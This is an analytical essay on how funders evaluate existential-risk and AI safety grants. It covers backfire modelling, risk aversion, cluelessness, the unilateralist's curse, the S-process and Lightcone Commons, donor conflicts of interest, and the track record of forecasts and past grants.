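A grant can backfire even when it pays for competent work. Research on a dangerous virus may help someone build it, and safety research may make AI systems more useful and so speed up their development. Critics of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI argue that it helped a company racing to build advanced AI.

Rethink Priorities (2023) modelled existential-risk projects that cost $100 million each and might backfire. The model leaves out the distant future and counts only people who live in the next 120 to 180 years, roughly up to the deaths of today's young adults' grandchildren or great-great-grandchildren. Nobody has to believe in a time of perils to accept it. It has four inputs:

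- the chance that the project has any effect on existential risk in that period
- the chance that the effect is good, if there is one
- the size of the harm if the project backfires, as a share of the good it would have done
- the number of basis points removed per $1 billion if the project goes well

Rethink Priorities gave these inputs different values in 12 scenarios. The table shows six of them, with malaria nets for comparison. In scenarios 1 and 9, a backfire does 10% to 100% as much harm as a success does good; in the others, the range is 10% to 60%.

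| Scenario | Chance of an effect | Chance that an effect is good | Basis points removed per $1 billion if it goes well | Mean basis points removed per $1 billion | Healthy years gained per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.5 to 5 | 0.2 | 13 |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.5 to 5 | 0.8 | 88 |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.5 to 5 | 1.6 | 188 |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 5 to 15 | 7.2 | 844 |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 50 to 150 | 6.9 | 806 |
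| 10 | 90% | 90% | 50 to 150 | 72 | 8,525 |
| Malaria nets | – | – | – | – | 19 |

Successful projects remove the same amount of risk in scenarios 1 and 4, but scenario 4 is about 14 times as good on average. It is almost ten times as good as malaria nets, while scenario 1 is slightly worse than nets. Scenarios 3 and 4 differ only in the chance that an effect is good. Raising that chance from 55% to 90% doubles the risk removed, so making a $100 million project safer could be worth as much as funding a second one.

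The means come from computer simulations that draw values from each range, so multiplying the midpoints only approximates them. For scenario 4, the midpoints are 2.75 basis points for a success and 35% for the relative size of a backfire:

**0.9 × (0.9 × 2.75 − 0.1 × 0.35 × 2.75) ≈ 2.1 basis points per $1 billion**

The simulated mean is 1.6, probably because the simulation draws values near the bottom of the range more often than values near the top.

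Rethink Priorities found that a project becomes about ten times as good as malaria nets if it costs about $670 million per basis point of risk removed (about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion). That is within Zhang's range of $100 million to $1 billion. The best scenario it considered possible, number 7, costs about $140 million per basis point. It classed scenario 10, at $14 million, as implausible. Sempere's $27 million for AI safety and the $33 million safety test example from earlier sections are therefore well below the cost in any scenario it found believable.

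Besides nets, a funder could support a campaign to free hens from cages. This gains the equivalent of about 1,130 healthy human years per $1,000 if hens' feelings count as much as Rethink Priorities estimates, which is more than scenario 7 achieves. If hens' feelings count for much less, the figure falls to 73.

Several of the model's assumptions favor existential-risk work. Every scenario has a positive average effect, and a backfire never does more harm than a success does good. With a 45% chance of backfire, the average effect would turn negative if the harm were only about 1.2 times as large as the benefit. The model also assumes that money doesn't become less effective as spending grows. A commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* guesses that further donations may achieve 10 to 100 times less per dollar than the first $1 billion. At a tenth of its original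 value, scenario 4 would be no better than nets.

### Aversion to making no difference

So far the funder has cared only about the average result. Some funders would accept a lower average to avoid wasting their money or doing harm. Rethink Priorities modelled this attitude by counting a project as useful only if it prevents a catastrophe, and as harmful only if it causes one. The funder then gives extra weight to the worse results.

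The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a formula for this kind of risk aversion, and a simplified version shows how strongly it can affect small chances. Suppose a project is 55% likely to cut existential risk by ten microdooms and 45% likely to raise it by five. The funder's money then has a 5.5 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 2.25 in a million chance of causing one. The average effect is a cut of 3.25 microdooms. A slightly cautious funder replaces each probability p, the chance of doing at least a certain amount of good, with p¹·¹. This hardly changes a 50% chance, which counts as about 47%, but it shrinks tiny chances much more:

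**value = g¹·¹ − (1 − (1 − b)¹·¹)**

In this formula, g is the chance of preventing a catastrophe and b is the chance of causing one. A g of 5.5 in a million counts as only 1.6, while a b of 2.25 in a million counts as 2.5, so the project now looks worse than doing nothing. If the chance of backfire were 10% instead of 45%, the same funder would still approve it.

Rethink Priorities used two more detailed versions of this attitude and found the same pattern. Slight aversion was enough to make all seven scenarios with a 45% chance of backfire worse than doing nothing, including scenario 9, which is about 40 times as good as nets on average. Scenario 4 stayed positive in both versions but was clearly better than nets in only one. Even scenario 7, with a 10% chance of backfire, turned negative in one version.

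Other kinds of caution give different results. A funder might give credit for lowering the probability of a catastrophe, whether or not the catastrophe would have happened. Scenario 3 then stays positive at both levels of caution tested, while scenarios 1 and 9 turn negative at the higher level. Another funder might care most about avoiding the worst outcomes for the world, such as extinction. If this aversion is moderate, all 12 scenarios stay positive unless the funder also strongly dislikes uncertain probabilities. Rethink Priorities writes that this attitude favours existential-risk work, but in its results scenario 4's lead over malaria nets falls from about tenfold to almost nothing.

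A commenter on Rethink Priorities's companion report doubts that risk aversion means much for losses other than money. Economists usually derive it from the fact that each extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many, but the thousandth life saved doesn't obviously matter less than the first. Aversion to making no difference also has the same problem as Buffon's threshold. A thousand projects like the one above would together cut existential risk by about 32 basis points in expectation, but if each depended on a different, slightly cautious funder, none would be funded. A funder who cares more about the world than about its own record should be reluctant to decide on this basis. A 45% chance of backfire is still a good reason to look for a safer version of the plan.

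### When nobody can tell whether a plan helps

A funder might estimate a 45% chance that a plan will backfire. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves considers cases where giving any such number may be unjustified. Some unpredictable effects cause little difficulty. Helping someone across the road may change when people meet and which children they have, and one of those children could become a dictator. But refusing to help could also lead to a dictator, and there is no reason to think either choice is more likely to do so, so a sensible person treats these effects as cancelling out.

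Cases with real arguments on both sides are harder, and Greaves calls this problem complex cluelessness. Saving children from malaria may affect population growth, which may help or hurt later generations. AI safety research may prevent a disaster or speed up the development of dangerous systems. The opposing arguments aren't symmetrical, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly, and nobody knows how to weigh them precisely.

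One response is to use a range of probabilities. Suppose a grant cuts existential risk by five microdooms if it helps and raises it by three if it backfires. If any chance of helping from 30% to 60% seems reasonable, the expected effect runs from 0.6 microdooms of added risk to 1.8 microdooms removed, so the funder can't say whether the grant is better than nothing. That would still be true if the grant were improved slightly to remove an extra 0.1 microdooms whatever happens.

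Anthony DiGiovanni takes this further in *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance* (2025). He argues that people haven't even thought of many of the ways their actions could affect the distant future, and can describe others only vaguely. Estimates of an action's overall effect should therefore span a very wide range, often too wide to show that one action does more good than another. If he is right, adding more steps to a cost-effectiveness model won't help much, because the missing considerations may outweigh those in the model.

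A common reply is that a funder has to choose, and should use its best single guess. At 45%, the middle of the range in the example, the grant removes about 0.6 microdooms in expectation. At 35%, it adds about 0.2, so the reply answers DiGiovanni only if the evidence gives some reason to favour 45% over 35%. Forecasters' success on short-term questions suggests that vague impressions can contain information, though nobody has tested this for forecasts spanning thousands of years.

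Leaving the money in a bank or spending it on malaria nets also has unpredictable long-run effects, so turning a plan down isn't a safe default. A funder can count only the effects on the next few generations, as Rethink Priorities did, but this ignores later effects without showing that they cancel out. This can be reasonable for a funder who feels a stronger duty to people alive now or soon. One who wants to do the most good for everyone who will ever live still has to deal with the uncertainty about later effects, and can at least favour plans that keep options open or help find out which effects are good.

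### One funder is enough

A harmful plan is more likely to go ahead when any one of several funders can pay for it. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. Suppose a project would do one unit of harm, and each of five funders estimates its value with an independent error that has a standard deviation of one unit. Each funder has a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking the project is good, but the chance that at least one does is 58%, and with ten funders it is 82%. The funder that pays is the one that most overestimated the project, much as in the optimiser's curse.

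The problem is worst when an action is hard to reverse. If four laboratories decide that the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus is too risky to publish but a fifth publishes it, the caution of the first four achieves nothing.

The funders could agree to let a majority decide or to give each funder a veto. The table compares these rules for the harmful project and for a project that would do one unit of good.

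| Rule for five funders | Chance that the harmful project goes ahead | Chance that the good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one funder can go ahead | 58% | 99.99% |
| A majority must agree | 3% | 97% |
| Any one funder can veto | 0.01% | 42% |

A veto almost always stops the harmful project, but it also stops the good one more than half the time. In this example, it does better than a majority vote only if harmful proposals outnumber good ones by about 18 to one. A veto makes more sense for a narrow class of projects whose harms would be permanent, because applicants can revise and resubmit a rejected plan, but nobody can take back a published virus sequence. The funders can reduce both kinds of error by sharing what they know before they vote. A funder that learns several others rejected a project because of possible harm should treat this as evidence against it, even if its own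 estimate is favourable.

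## How do grant-makers decide in practice?

Most funders of existential-risk work choose a problem first and look for plans afterwards. They weigh the size of the danger mainly when they decide which fields deserve specialists and a budget. When an investigator later reads a proposal, the main questions are whether the team can do what it promises and whether that would change anything.

### Problems first, then plans

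Coefficient Giving divides its money among funds for particular problem areas, which it picks by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Specialists then look for gaps within each area. In Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026), Abbey Chaver, who works on AI security, says she started by mapping the security research that seemed most necessary for AI to go well, then estimated how many people were doing each kind. The map was a judgment of importance and the headcount a judgment of neglectedness, but neither showed whether any particular plan would work.

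Investigators judge the chance of success when they review a proposal. Chaver's colleague Trevor Levin asks early on what evidence would be most likely to change his mind. If a proposal looks weak but covers a subject he doesn't know, he might arrange a fifteen-minute call with an expert. If he mainly worries that the project's leader has too many commitments, he talks to the leader to see how well they have thought through the details and the ways the project could fail.

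Chris Bakerlee, who works on biosecurity, spent just under two months assessing a fellowship programme for researchers on AI and biology. He tested the applicants' claim that the field was short of people, which partly concerns neglectedness. He also asked colleagues about the applicants' track record, worked through the theory of change and its possible harms, and suggested changes to the programme. For a much smaller grant, which paid a recent graduate to move into biosecurity, he had one conversation and made a couple of reference checks. None of the three describes calculating a price per basis point.

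### Larger grants and faster decisions

The foundation's spending on these problems has grown very quickly. The table combines figures from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) and *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

| Commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and building up the field | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
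| Of which the technical AI safety team | $46 million | $157 million | – |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, about as much as in all of 2025. In March, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had written that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time creating organisations that could use more money later.

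Single grants have grown too. The foundation approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that does alignment research (research on making AI systems do what people intend). That is more than the technical AI safety team gave in all of 2025, across more than 200 grants.

Coefficient Giving has also shortened its investigations. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. The foundation approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Tsimerman is setting up an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety.

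The foundation gives two reasons for the hurry. First, AI able to transform society may arrive within the next few years, so work that starts late may not finish in time. Second, the foundation expects a lot of new philanthropic money, and organisations need time to hire and plan before they can spend it well. Both reasons depend on forecasts. The foundation thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if AI progressed slowly, but if the new money doesn't come, some organisations will have grown to a size that nobody else will pay for.

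### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, uses a more mathematical method called the S-process. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been an evaluator for the fund four times, explains the method in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026). For each applicant, an evaluator draws a curve that shows how valuable each further dollar would be. The evaluators then take turns giving money to the applicant for whom their own curves show the highest remaining value.

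Suppose two evaluators each control $200,000, and three projects have applied. The numbers are invented scores for the value of a dollar at each stage.

| | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 | Third $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator 1** | | | |
| Laboratory | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Policy group | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Training course | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| **Evaluator 2** | | | |
| Laboratory | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Policy group | 9 | 2 | 1 |
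| Training course | 8 | 6 | 4 |

Evaluator 1 goes first and gives $100,000 to the laboratory, which evaluator 1 scores at 10. Evaluator 2 gives $100,000 to the policy group, which evaluator 2 scores at 9. Because evaluator 2 has already paid for the policy group's first $100,000, evaluator 1's best remaining choice is the group's second $100,000, which evaluator 1 scores at 7. Evaluator 2 then chooses the training course, which evaluator 2 scores at 8. The laboratory and the course end up with $100,000 each and the policy group with $200,000.

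Evaluator 1 would have given the training course nothing if they had allocated the whole $400,000. Under the S-process, one enthusiastic evaluator is enough to fund a project. This helps unusual ideas that a committee might reject, but it also means that a project can be funded because one evaluator is badly mistaken about it.

The evaluators can change their curves after discussing them. Donors to the Survival and Flourishing Fund can also draw curves for the evaluators, which set how much money each evaluator directs. In the fund's 2023 round, donors could adjust the final grants.

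A curve combines importance and the chance of success in one number. An evaluator who thinks the danger is enormous but the team is weak may draw the same curve as one who thinks the danger is modest and the team is excellent. Zvi complains that the value of a dollar has to reflect many conflicting considerations, though he doubts that anyone can avoid this. Evaluators who disagree about a project have to talk or read each other's notes to find out why.

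Grant-makers have little time to assess each application. The 2026 round had more than 200 applications even after an initial filter, and the fund asks each evaluator for about 30 hours, or about nine minutes per application if spread evenly. Zvi has always worked more than the requested hours, sometimes several times more, and thought the process was "clearly breaking down".

### Splitting the bill

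In summer 2026, Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, opened the method to more donors. His platform, described in *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), lets donors rank projects themselves or pass their money to evaluators they trust. Evaluators don't have to consider every application, so they can stick to subjects they know.

When several donors want the same project, they share its cost in proportion to their budgets:

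**a donor's share = cost × donor's budget ÷ total budget of all the donors who want the project**

If one donor has $3 million to give and another has $1 million, and they split a $400,000 project in proportion to their budgets, they pay $300,000 and $100,000. If the smaller donor thinks the project should get $500,000 but the larger one would stop at $400,000, the smaller donor pays the last $100,000 alone, for a total of $200,000.

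This rule is meant to stop donors from waiting for each other. An investor who backs a good company early gets more shares for each dollar. Lightcone Commons points out that a charitable donor instead gains by going last, because others may already have paid. Applying the rule is also much simpler than calculating Shapley values, since it requires only the donors' budgets and the amounts they want each project to have.

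The donor with $1 million can still cheat by leaving the project off the list. The other donor may then pay the full $400,000, which frees $100,000 of the first donor's money for something else. Zvi accepts that such tricks exist but thinks other participants would notice them. That is plausible in a small group whose members can see each other's rankings, but less so if the platform attracts hundreds of strangers.

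No donor or evaluator can block another's grant. Habryka wants people with very different views to be able to use the platform together, but without a veto, a harmful project needs only one optimistic backer to get funded, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Participants can read most of each other's evaluations before they commit money, so a donor may see a warning first.

Habryka expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round. His tentative list included $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that others gave as much, and about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose foundation, Good Ventures, is Coefficient Giving's largest source of money. The Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund, which focuses on AI risk, planned to give about $2 million each. If every donor on the list had given the stated amount, Tallinn would have paid about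 41% of the cost of any project they all wanted. Applications closed on 23 August, and by mid-November Lightcone Commons had announced that the first round's grants were decided.

### Scores, clear explanations and pitches

The Long-Term Future Fund has relied more on agreement among its members than the S-process does. In one early round, members scored each proposal, argued about it in meetings and revised their votes. Almost every successful applicant had at least two fairly strong supporters and a combined score above 3. A project with one passionate backer can therefore do better in the S-process than it would have done in that round. The scores cover importance and the chance of success, but the fund's purpose limits how much importance can vary, so much of the argument is about people and plans.

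The Long-Term Future Fund's grants are also much smaller than Coefficient Giving's. Its payout report for January 2022 to April 2023 lists 327 grants worth $12.2 million, or about $37,000 each. The fund accepted 37% of applications and took a median of 29 days to respond. Two months of investigation could easily cost as much as one of these grants.

Longview Philanthropy advises large donors and runs a public fund. It looks for projects with a legible theory of change, meaning one that donors can easily follow. This partly tests the chance of success, because people with a muddled plan usually have trouble explaining it. But it also puts some good technical research at a disadvantage, because that research is hard to explain. Founders Pledge often looks for the best plan within a cause that its members have already chosen, as it does with its climate fund.

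Donors outside this community often do much less to compare causes. The Audacious Project, a group of wealthy families that works with the conference organisation TED, takes more than a year to choose non-profits and help them improve their plans for expansion. AP's *TED’s Audacious Project raised $1B from donors in 2 days* (2026) reports that 35 families then met in California and committed $1.03 billion to more than a dozen groups. These included a programme to prevent homelessness, a laboratory building a computer model of a cell, and a charity that provides health services to teenage girls in Africa.

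The long selection process mostly tests whether each group can deliver. The donors decide how much each problem matters when they choose their gifts. One donor told AP that some people bring a binder full of notes, while others watch the videos and see what interests them. Many give more than they had planned after hearing what others in the room have promised. This is a good way to raise money, but it gives little help to a donor who wants to compare homelessness with pandemics.

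### How much do explicit estimates matter?

Coefficient Giving makes explicit calculations most openly in global health and economic policy. Zvi (2026), in *Giving Tuesday*, quotes its staff member Dylan Matthews on the Jones Act, an American law that restricts which ships can carry goods between US ports. The foundation's teams in that division want each dollar they spend to produce at least 1,000 of the foundation's own units of benefit. Matthews calculated that, at this bar, the foundation would pay $1.7 million for a 1% chance of repealing the law ten years early. The benefit of early repeal would then be about 170 billion units:

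**$1.7 million × 1,000 ÷ 0.01 = 170 billion**

Economists can use shipping data to debate that figure, but it only measures what a 1% chance is worth. Somebody still has to judge whether a particular campaign would produce that chance, and people have been trying to repeal the law for about a century.

For existential risk, both the size of the problem and the chance that a plan works are uncertain. Estimates affect the budgets for fields such as AI and biosecurity, but within a field, investigators mostly use expert judgment, much as Sempere describes. They may think in rough numbers without publishing them. Zvi's curves are also numerical, but a score of 8 doesn't correspond to any stated reduction in risk.

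Estimates also can't settle everything in practice, because a ranking of applications leaves out organisations that don't exist yet. Berger writes in his letter that the foundation has usually tried to equalise marginal returns, so that the last dollar does as much good in one fund as in another. He now wants staff to spend less time on such comparisons and more on taking responsibility for whole problems. Many of the foundation's best grants were far above its bar, but the organisations that received them didn't exist until staff had recruited a founder. Berger also sees a danger that funders who take the new approach may come to treat grantees as subcontractors for their own strategy. A funder that supports anything above the bar can back a good plan it would never have thought of.

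Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and runs a small grants programme, is trying to make the hidden judgments explicit. In *Open Thread 456*, from October 2026, he asks people who know the field to assign values to about 80 possible achievements in AI safety. A second survey asks them to predict his answers. If two people value an achievement differently but predict the same answer from him, they probably disagree about the world or about ethics. If their predictions also vary widely, much of the variation may come from the difficulty of turning any opinion into a number. Alexander hopes to use the answers to model part of AI grant-making and perhaps one day automate it. The answers would help a grant-maker judge how important an achievement is, but the grant-maker would still have to judge how likely an applicant was to accomplish it.

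### Too few grant-makers

Coefficient Giving says staff time, not money, is the main limit on its impact. A new AI grant-maker there can expect to direct more than $30 million in the first year. Smaller funders have the same problem. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 654 applications and 42 grants, and Alexander turned down some promising ideas because he and his helpers couldn't examine them closely enough.

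Alexander has questioned whether the shortage is as serious as Coefficient Giving claims. He could name five established AI safety groups that he thought could each use another $10 million. SFF distributes millions of dollars with part-time evaluators who work for a month or two, and he asked why, if that works, a large foundation can't do the same.

Staff at Coefficient Giving replied that some of these groups want money from other sources to avoid depending on one funder, and that some could use more money well, but not well enough to meet the foundation's bar. In those cases, more grant-makers wouldn't help. They also said that some groups were waiting for an investigation, and that finding a founder and setting up an organisation takes far more time per dollar than answering applications. This is reasonable, but it means the shortage of grant-makers depends partly on strategy, because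 a foundation that accepted a lower bar or created fewer organisations could spend its money with fewer people.

### What shorter investigations cost

Quick reviews let a grant-maker consider more plans but lead to more mistakes. In an invented example, a grant-maker has 400 hours and a quarter of all plans are good. A thorough review takes 40 hours, and the grant-maker then approves 90% of the good plans and 10% of the bad ones. A quick review takes 10 hours, and the grant-maker then approves 70% of the good plans and 30% of the bad ones.

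| Result of 400 hours' work | Thorough reviews | Quick reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals reviewed | 10 | 40 |
| Good plans funded | 2.25 | 7 |
| Bad plans funded | 0.75 | 9 |
| Net benefit if bad plans do nothing | 2.25 | 7 |
| Net benefit if a bad plan does half as much harm as a good one does good | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Net benefit if it does equal harm | 1.5 | −2 |

If bad plans only waste money, quick reviews achieve three times as much as thorough ones. They remain better until a bad plan does about 58% as much harm as a good one does good. But if every grant costs $5 million, a funder spends $11.4 million for each good plan with quick reviews, compared with $6.7 million with thorough ones. A funder that is short of staff can accept the extra cost, but one that is short of money should not.

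Coefficient Giving's approach partly fits this reasoning. It has cut steps mainly for grants clearly above its bar, and Berger's letter proposes shorter investigations for lower-risk grants. But a funder often discovers how risky a plan is by investigating it. Safety research that might also speed up AI development can look harmless until somebody with the right expertise asks about it, and requiring fewer approvals leaves fewer people who might ask.

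Grant-makers with less time have to rely more on references and reputation. That probably works well for renewals, such as the more than $70 million over two years that the foundation's staff recommended for Redwood Research, an established AI safety laboratory. It works less well for applicants nobody in the field knows. For urgent cases, Lightcone Commons lets a donor give a trusted person a budget for immediate grants. If the next full round supports the project, the money it awards refills that budget. That round also serves as a review of the hurried decision, although by then the project has already spent some of the money.

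### Money from AI companies

Some of the largest donors to AI safety have also invested in the companies that the work is supposed to make safer. Tallinn led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part in it. Such investors may have bought shares partly to support a company that seemed more careful than its rivals, but they may also lose money if a grant leads to strict regulation or delays the release of new models. If a donor holds $1 billion in such shares and a proposed law would reduce their value by 5%, a successful $2 million campaign for the law would cost that donor $52 million in total. The prospect of such a loss can affect which plans seem reasonable, even to a donor acting in good faith.

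The field may soon depend more heavily on such shares. Zvi expects a great deal of new money from people who can sell shares when Anthropic and OpenAI list on the stock market. Grant-makers at Coefficient Giving believe that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over several years, partly as investments. How much arrives will depend on share prices. In October 2026, Astral Codex Ten noted talk that Anthropic's expected value had fallen by a quarter, from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion, though it was still around $2 trillion on two prediction markets. If a fall of that size followed an accident that led governments to restrict AI, safety groups could lose income just when officials most wanted their advice.

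Donors can reduce the conflict by selling their shares before they give, or by letting people without shares choose the grants. Letting others choose creates its own problems, because the field is small and most experts have ties to someone seeking a grant. Berger discloses in his letter that his wife works at the training programme MATS, which his foundation has supported. The first evaluators for Lightcone Commons include senior staff from research groups that could apply for grants, as well as Habryka himself. The head of the Long-Term Future Fund also manages the ARM Fund and evaluates for Lightcone Commons, so three apparently separate sources of support for a project may reflect one person's opinion.

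Lightcone Commons pays evaluators 2% of the money they direct, so someone who directs $2 million earns $40,000 whether or not the grants turn out well. An evaluator who advises donors to keep their money earns nothing. The fee rewards evaluators for winning donors' trust, which may or may not reflect good judgment. Other evaluators and donors can see the rankings by default, so they can at least notice when someone puts their own employer or a friend near the top.

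## Do past forecasts and grants bear the estimates out?

Grant-makers rely heavily on judgment, so their past judgments are worth checking. Some funders wrote down probabilities for what their grantees would do and later compared them with what happened. A few people have also looked into what came of old grants.

### How accurate are forecasts about grants?

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, began attaching probabilities to its grants in about 2016. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, explained that staff hoped to measure their accuracy later and learn from it. An investigator might give a 70% chance that a charity will have staff in two more European countries by a certain date, or an 80% chance that the foundation will want to renew the grant. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reported that by March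 2022 staff had made 2,850 forecasts and scored 743 of them as true or false.

Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's staff averaged 0.217, only a little better.

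Slides from a workshop talk, Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, split the score into three parts:

**0.004 (miscalibration) − 0.037 (resolution) + 0.250 (uncertainty) = 0.217**

The uncertainty term depends only on how often the events happened. About half did, so the term is about as large as it can be. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often events given those probabilities happened. A value of 0.004 corresponds to a typical gap of about six percentage points, which is fairly small.

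Resolution measures how well the forecasts separated the events that happened from those that didn't, and it could have been as high as 0.25. An investigator would score 0.037 by sorting grantees' milestones into two equal groups, if grantees met 69% of the milestones in one group and 31% in the other. That sorting is useful, but grantees would still miss nearly a third of the milestones in the more promising group. Someone who said 50% about everything would have been almost perfectly calibrated on these questions, but would have had no resolution.

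Muehlhauser's explanation, as Prieto reports it, is that people can become well calibrated by learning the limits of their knowledge, but improving resolution requires gathering information about each case, and most of these forecasts took only seconds or minutes. Untrained volunteers in the first year of the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, scored about 0.21, and users of the forecasting website Metaculus averaged 0.150. These comparisons are rough because both groups answered different questions and could update their forecasts.

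The foundation's staff did worst when they felt most certain. Of the eight events they thought at least 90% likely, five happened. The sample is small, but bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If the events had been independent and each 95% likely, the chance of three or more not happening would have been below 1%.

A reader pointed out that several other groups of forecasts also tended to be overconfident. In reply, Prieto fitted a line to the results, where a slope of 1 would mean no overconfidence. The 95% confidence interval for the slope was 0.77 to just under 1. If the slope is in the middle of that range, a funder should read a 90% forecast as about 85%, and a 10% forecast as about 15%.

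The record has other weaknesses. The investigator who made a forecast usually also scored it, and may have chosen an easy question or judged an unclear result generously. Staff had not yet scored 487 of the 1,345 forecasts that were due, mostly because they were waiting to see whether to renew the grant. Long-range forecasts were about as accurate as the others, but investigators may have avoided long-range questions that looked hard.

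Most of the questions concerned hiring, publications and other near-term outcomes, not existential risk. The Brier score also weights every forecast equally, regardless of its importance. An investigator could correctly predict ten new hires, fail to foresee that the research would help someone build a weapon, and still score well.

### What GiveWell found when it looked back

GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) describes a similar pattern in global health. GiveWell's researchers made 660 forecasts between 2021 and 2023, of which 198 had resolved. Events they gave a 17% chance on average happened 25% of the time, and events they considered likely happened slightly less often than they expected. They were also often too optimistic about how long work would take. GiveWell did not publish a Brier score, so these figures don't show whether its researchers were better than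 Open Philanthropy's at separating successes from failures.

GiveWell has since gone beyond forecasts of single events and re-estimated the whole effect of some grants. *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (July 2025) covers two programmes in Nigeria. New Incentives pays parents a small sum to have their children vaccinated, and Helen Keller Intl supports campaigns that give children vitamin A. The table gives cost-effectiveness as a multiple of GiveWell's usual benchmark, giving cash to poor households.

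| | New Incentives | Helen Keller Intl |
|---|---|---|
| Money reviewed | $17 million | $5.5 million |
| Deaths averted, first estimate | 4,300 | 2,200 |
| Deaths averted, later estimate | 7,900 | 450 |
| Cost-effectiveness, first estimate | 11 times cash | 24 times cash |
| Cost-effectiveness, later estimate | 25 times cash | 2 to 11 times cash, depending on the state |

Helen Keller's vitamin A programme had looked about twice as good as New Incentives, but later estimates put it at less than half as good. New Incentives did better than expected because the cost of enrolling a child fell from about $40 to $20. Helen Keller's programme did worse because vitamin A deficiency was less common than GiveWell had thought and more children would have received supplements without the programme. The later estimates can be wrong too, as GiveWell found twelve days after publishing its review, when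 it discovered a mistake that had roughly halved its estimate of the deaths averted by New Incentives.

In June 2026, GiveWell added a $65 million grant for chlorine dispensers, which let villagers treat their drinking water, to *Looking Back to Give Better*. About a third as many people were using the dispensers as GiveWell had estimated. The charity's routine monitoring had missed the problem, which emerged after a separate study in Kenya. GiveWell had forecast a 60% chance that the programme would still look at least six to eight times as good as giving cash by April 2023, but it had too little new data by then to check.

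Another case is closer to policy work on existential risk. GiveWell spent $13 million on advisers who helped Tanzania's government improve treatment for children with pneumonia. The share of clinics stocking the right drug rose from about 48% to 90%, but the government was already working towards this, so GiveWell is less sure how much difference the advisers made. A funder that paid for an AI safety test would face the same difficulty if regulators adopted it.

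GiveWell's first estimates for the two Nigerian programmes were off by factors of about two and five, even though it could use surveys, prices and data on child health. Estimates of existential risk are not based on comparable data, so they are unlikely to be more accurate.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's early grants

Few people have tried to check how grants aimed at existential risk turned out. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked at two rounds of grants at least two years after the fund made them. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest, and sorted the other 23 by outcome.

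| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven grants did at least as well as expected, which is 48% of the grants and 41% of the money. Most of the uncertainty comes from the six grants in the last row. If all six succeeded, the success rate would be 74%. Sempere had mostly relied on quick internet searches, and at first he took a lack of results as a sign of failure. When he followed up on some of the grants, he found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

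One of the successes was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere calculated a cost of about 7 cents per view, though Miles also had other income. It was much harder to find out whether the views led anyone to become a researcher or a donor, which a funder would need to know to convert the cost per view into a cost per basis point of existential risk reduced.

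Sempere was a little disappointed by the results, but thought they might mean the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy for years, set a much bolder standard with hits-based giving. He said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* that his job was to find ten things to do and have nine fail for the sake of one big success. By that standard, 11 successes out of 23 would look too high, but Sempere was mostly counting grantees who did what they had set out to do, which happens far more often than the large successes Karnofsky had in mind.

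The most practical finding was that applicants who had already done similar work did noticeably better. A fund could improve its chances of success by choosing such applicants, but it would then tend to favour people who could afford to work unpaid first.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

The field's most disputed grant is the $30 million that Open Philanthropy recommended for OpenAI in March 2017, at $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI was then a small non-profit laboratory. In return, Karnofsky joined its board and, with one other member, oversaw its work on safety and governance.

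Open Philanthropy (2017) explained that the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on the work the money would pay for. Karnofsky would encourage research on alignment and on future policy problems. The foundation expected its support to make safety research more respectable and to help the foundation get to know leading researchers. It also argued that if AI able to transform society arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important and have more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk.

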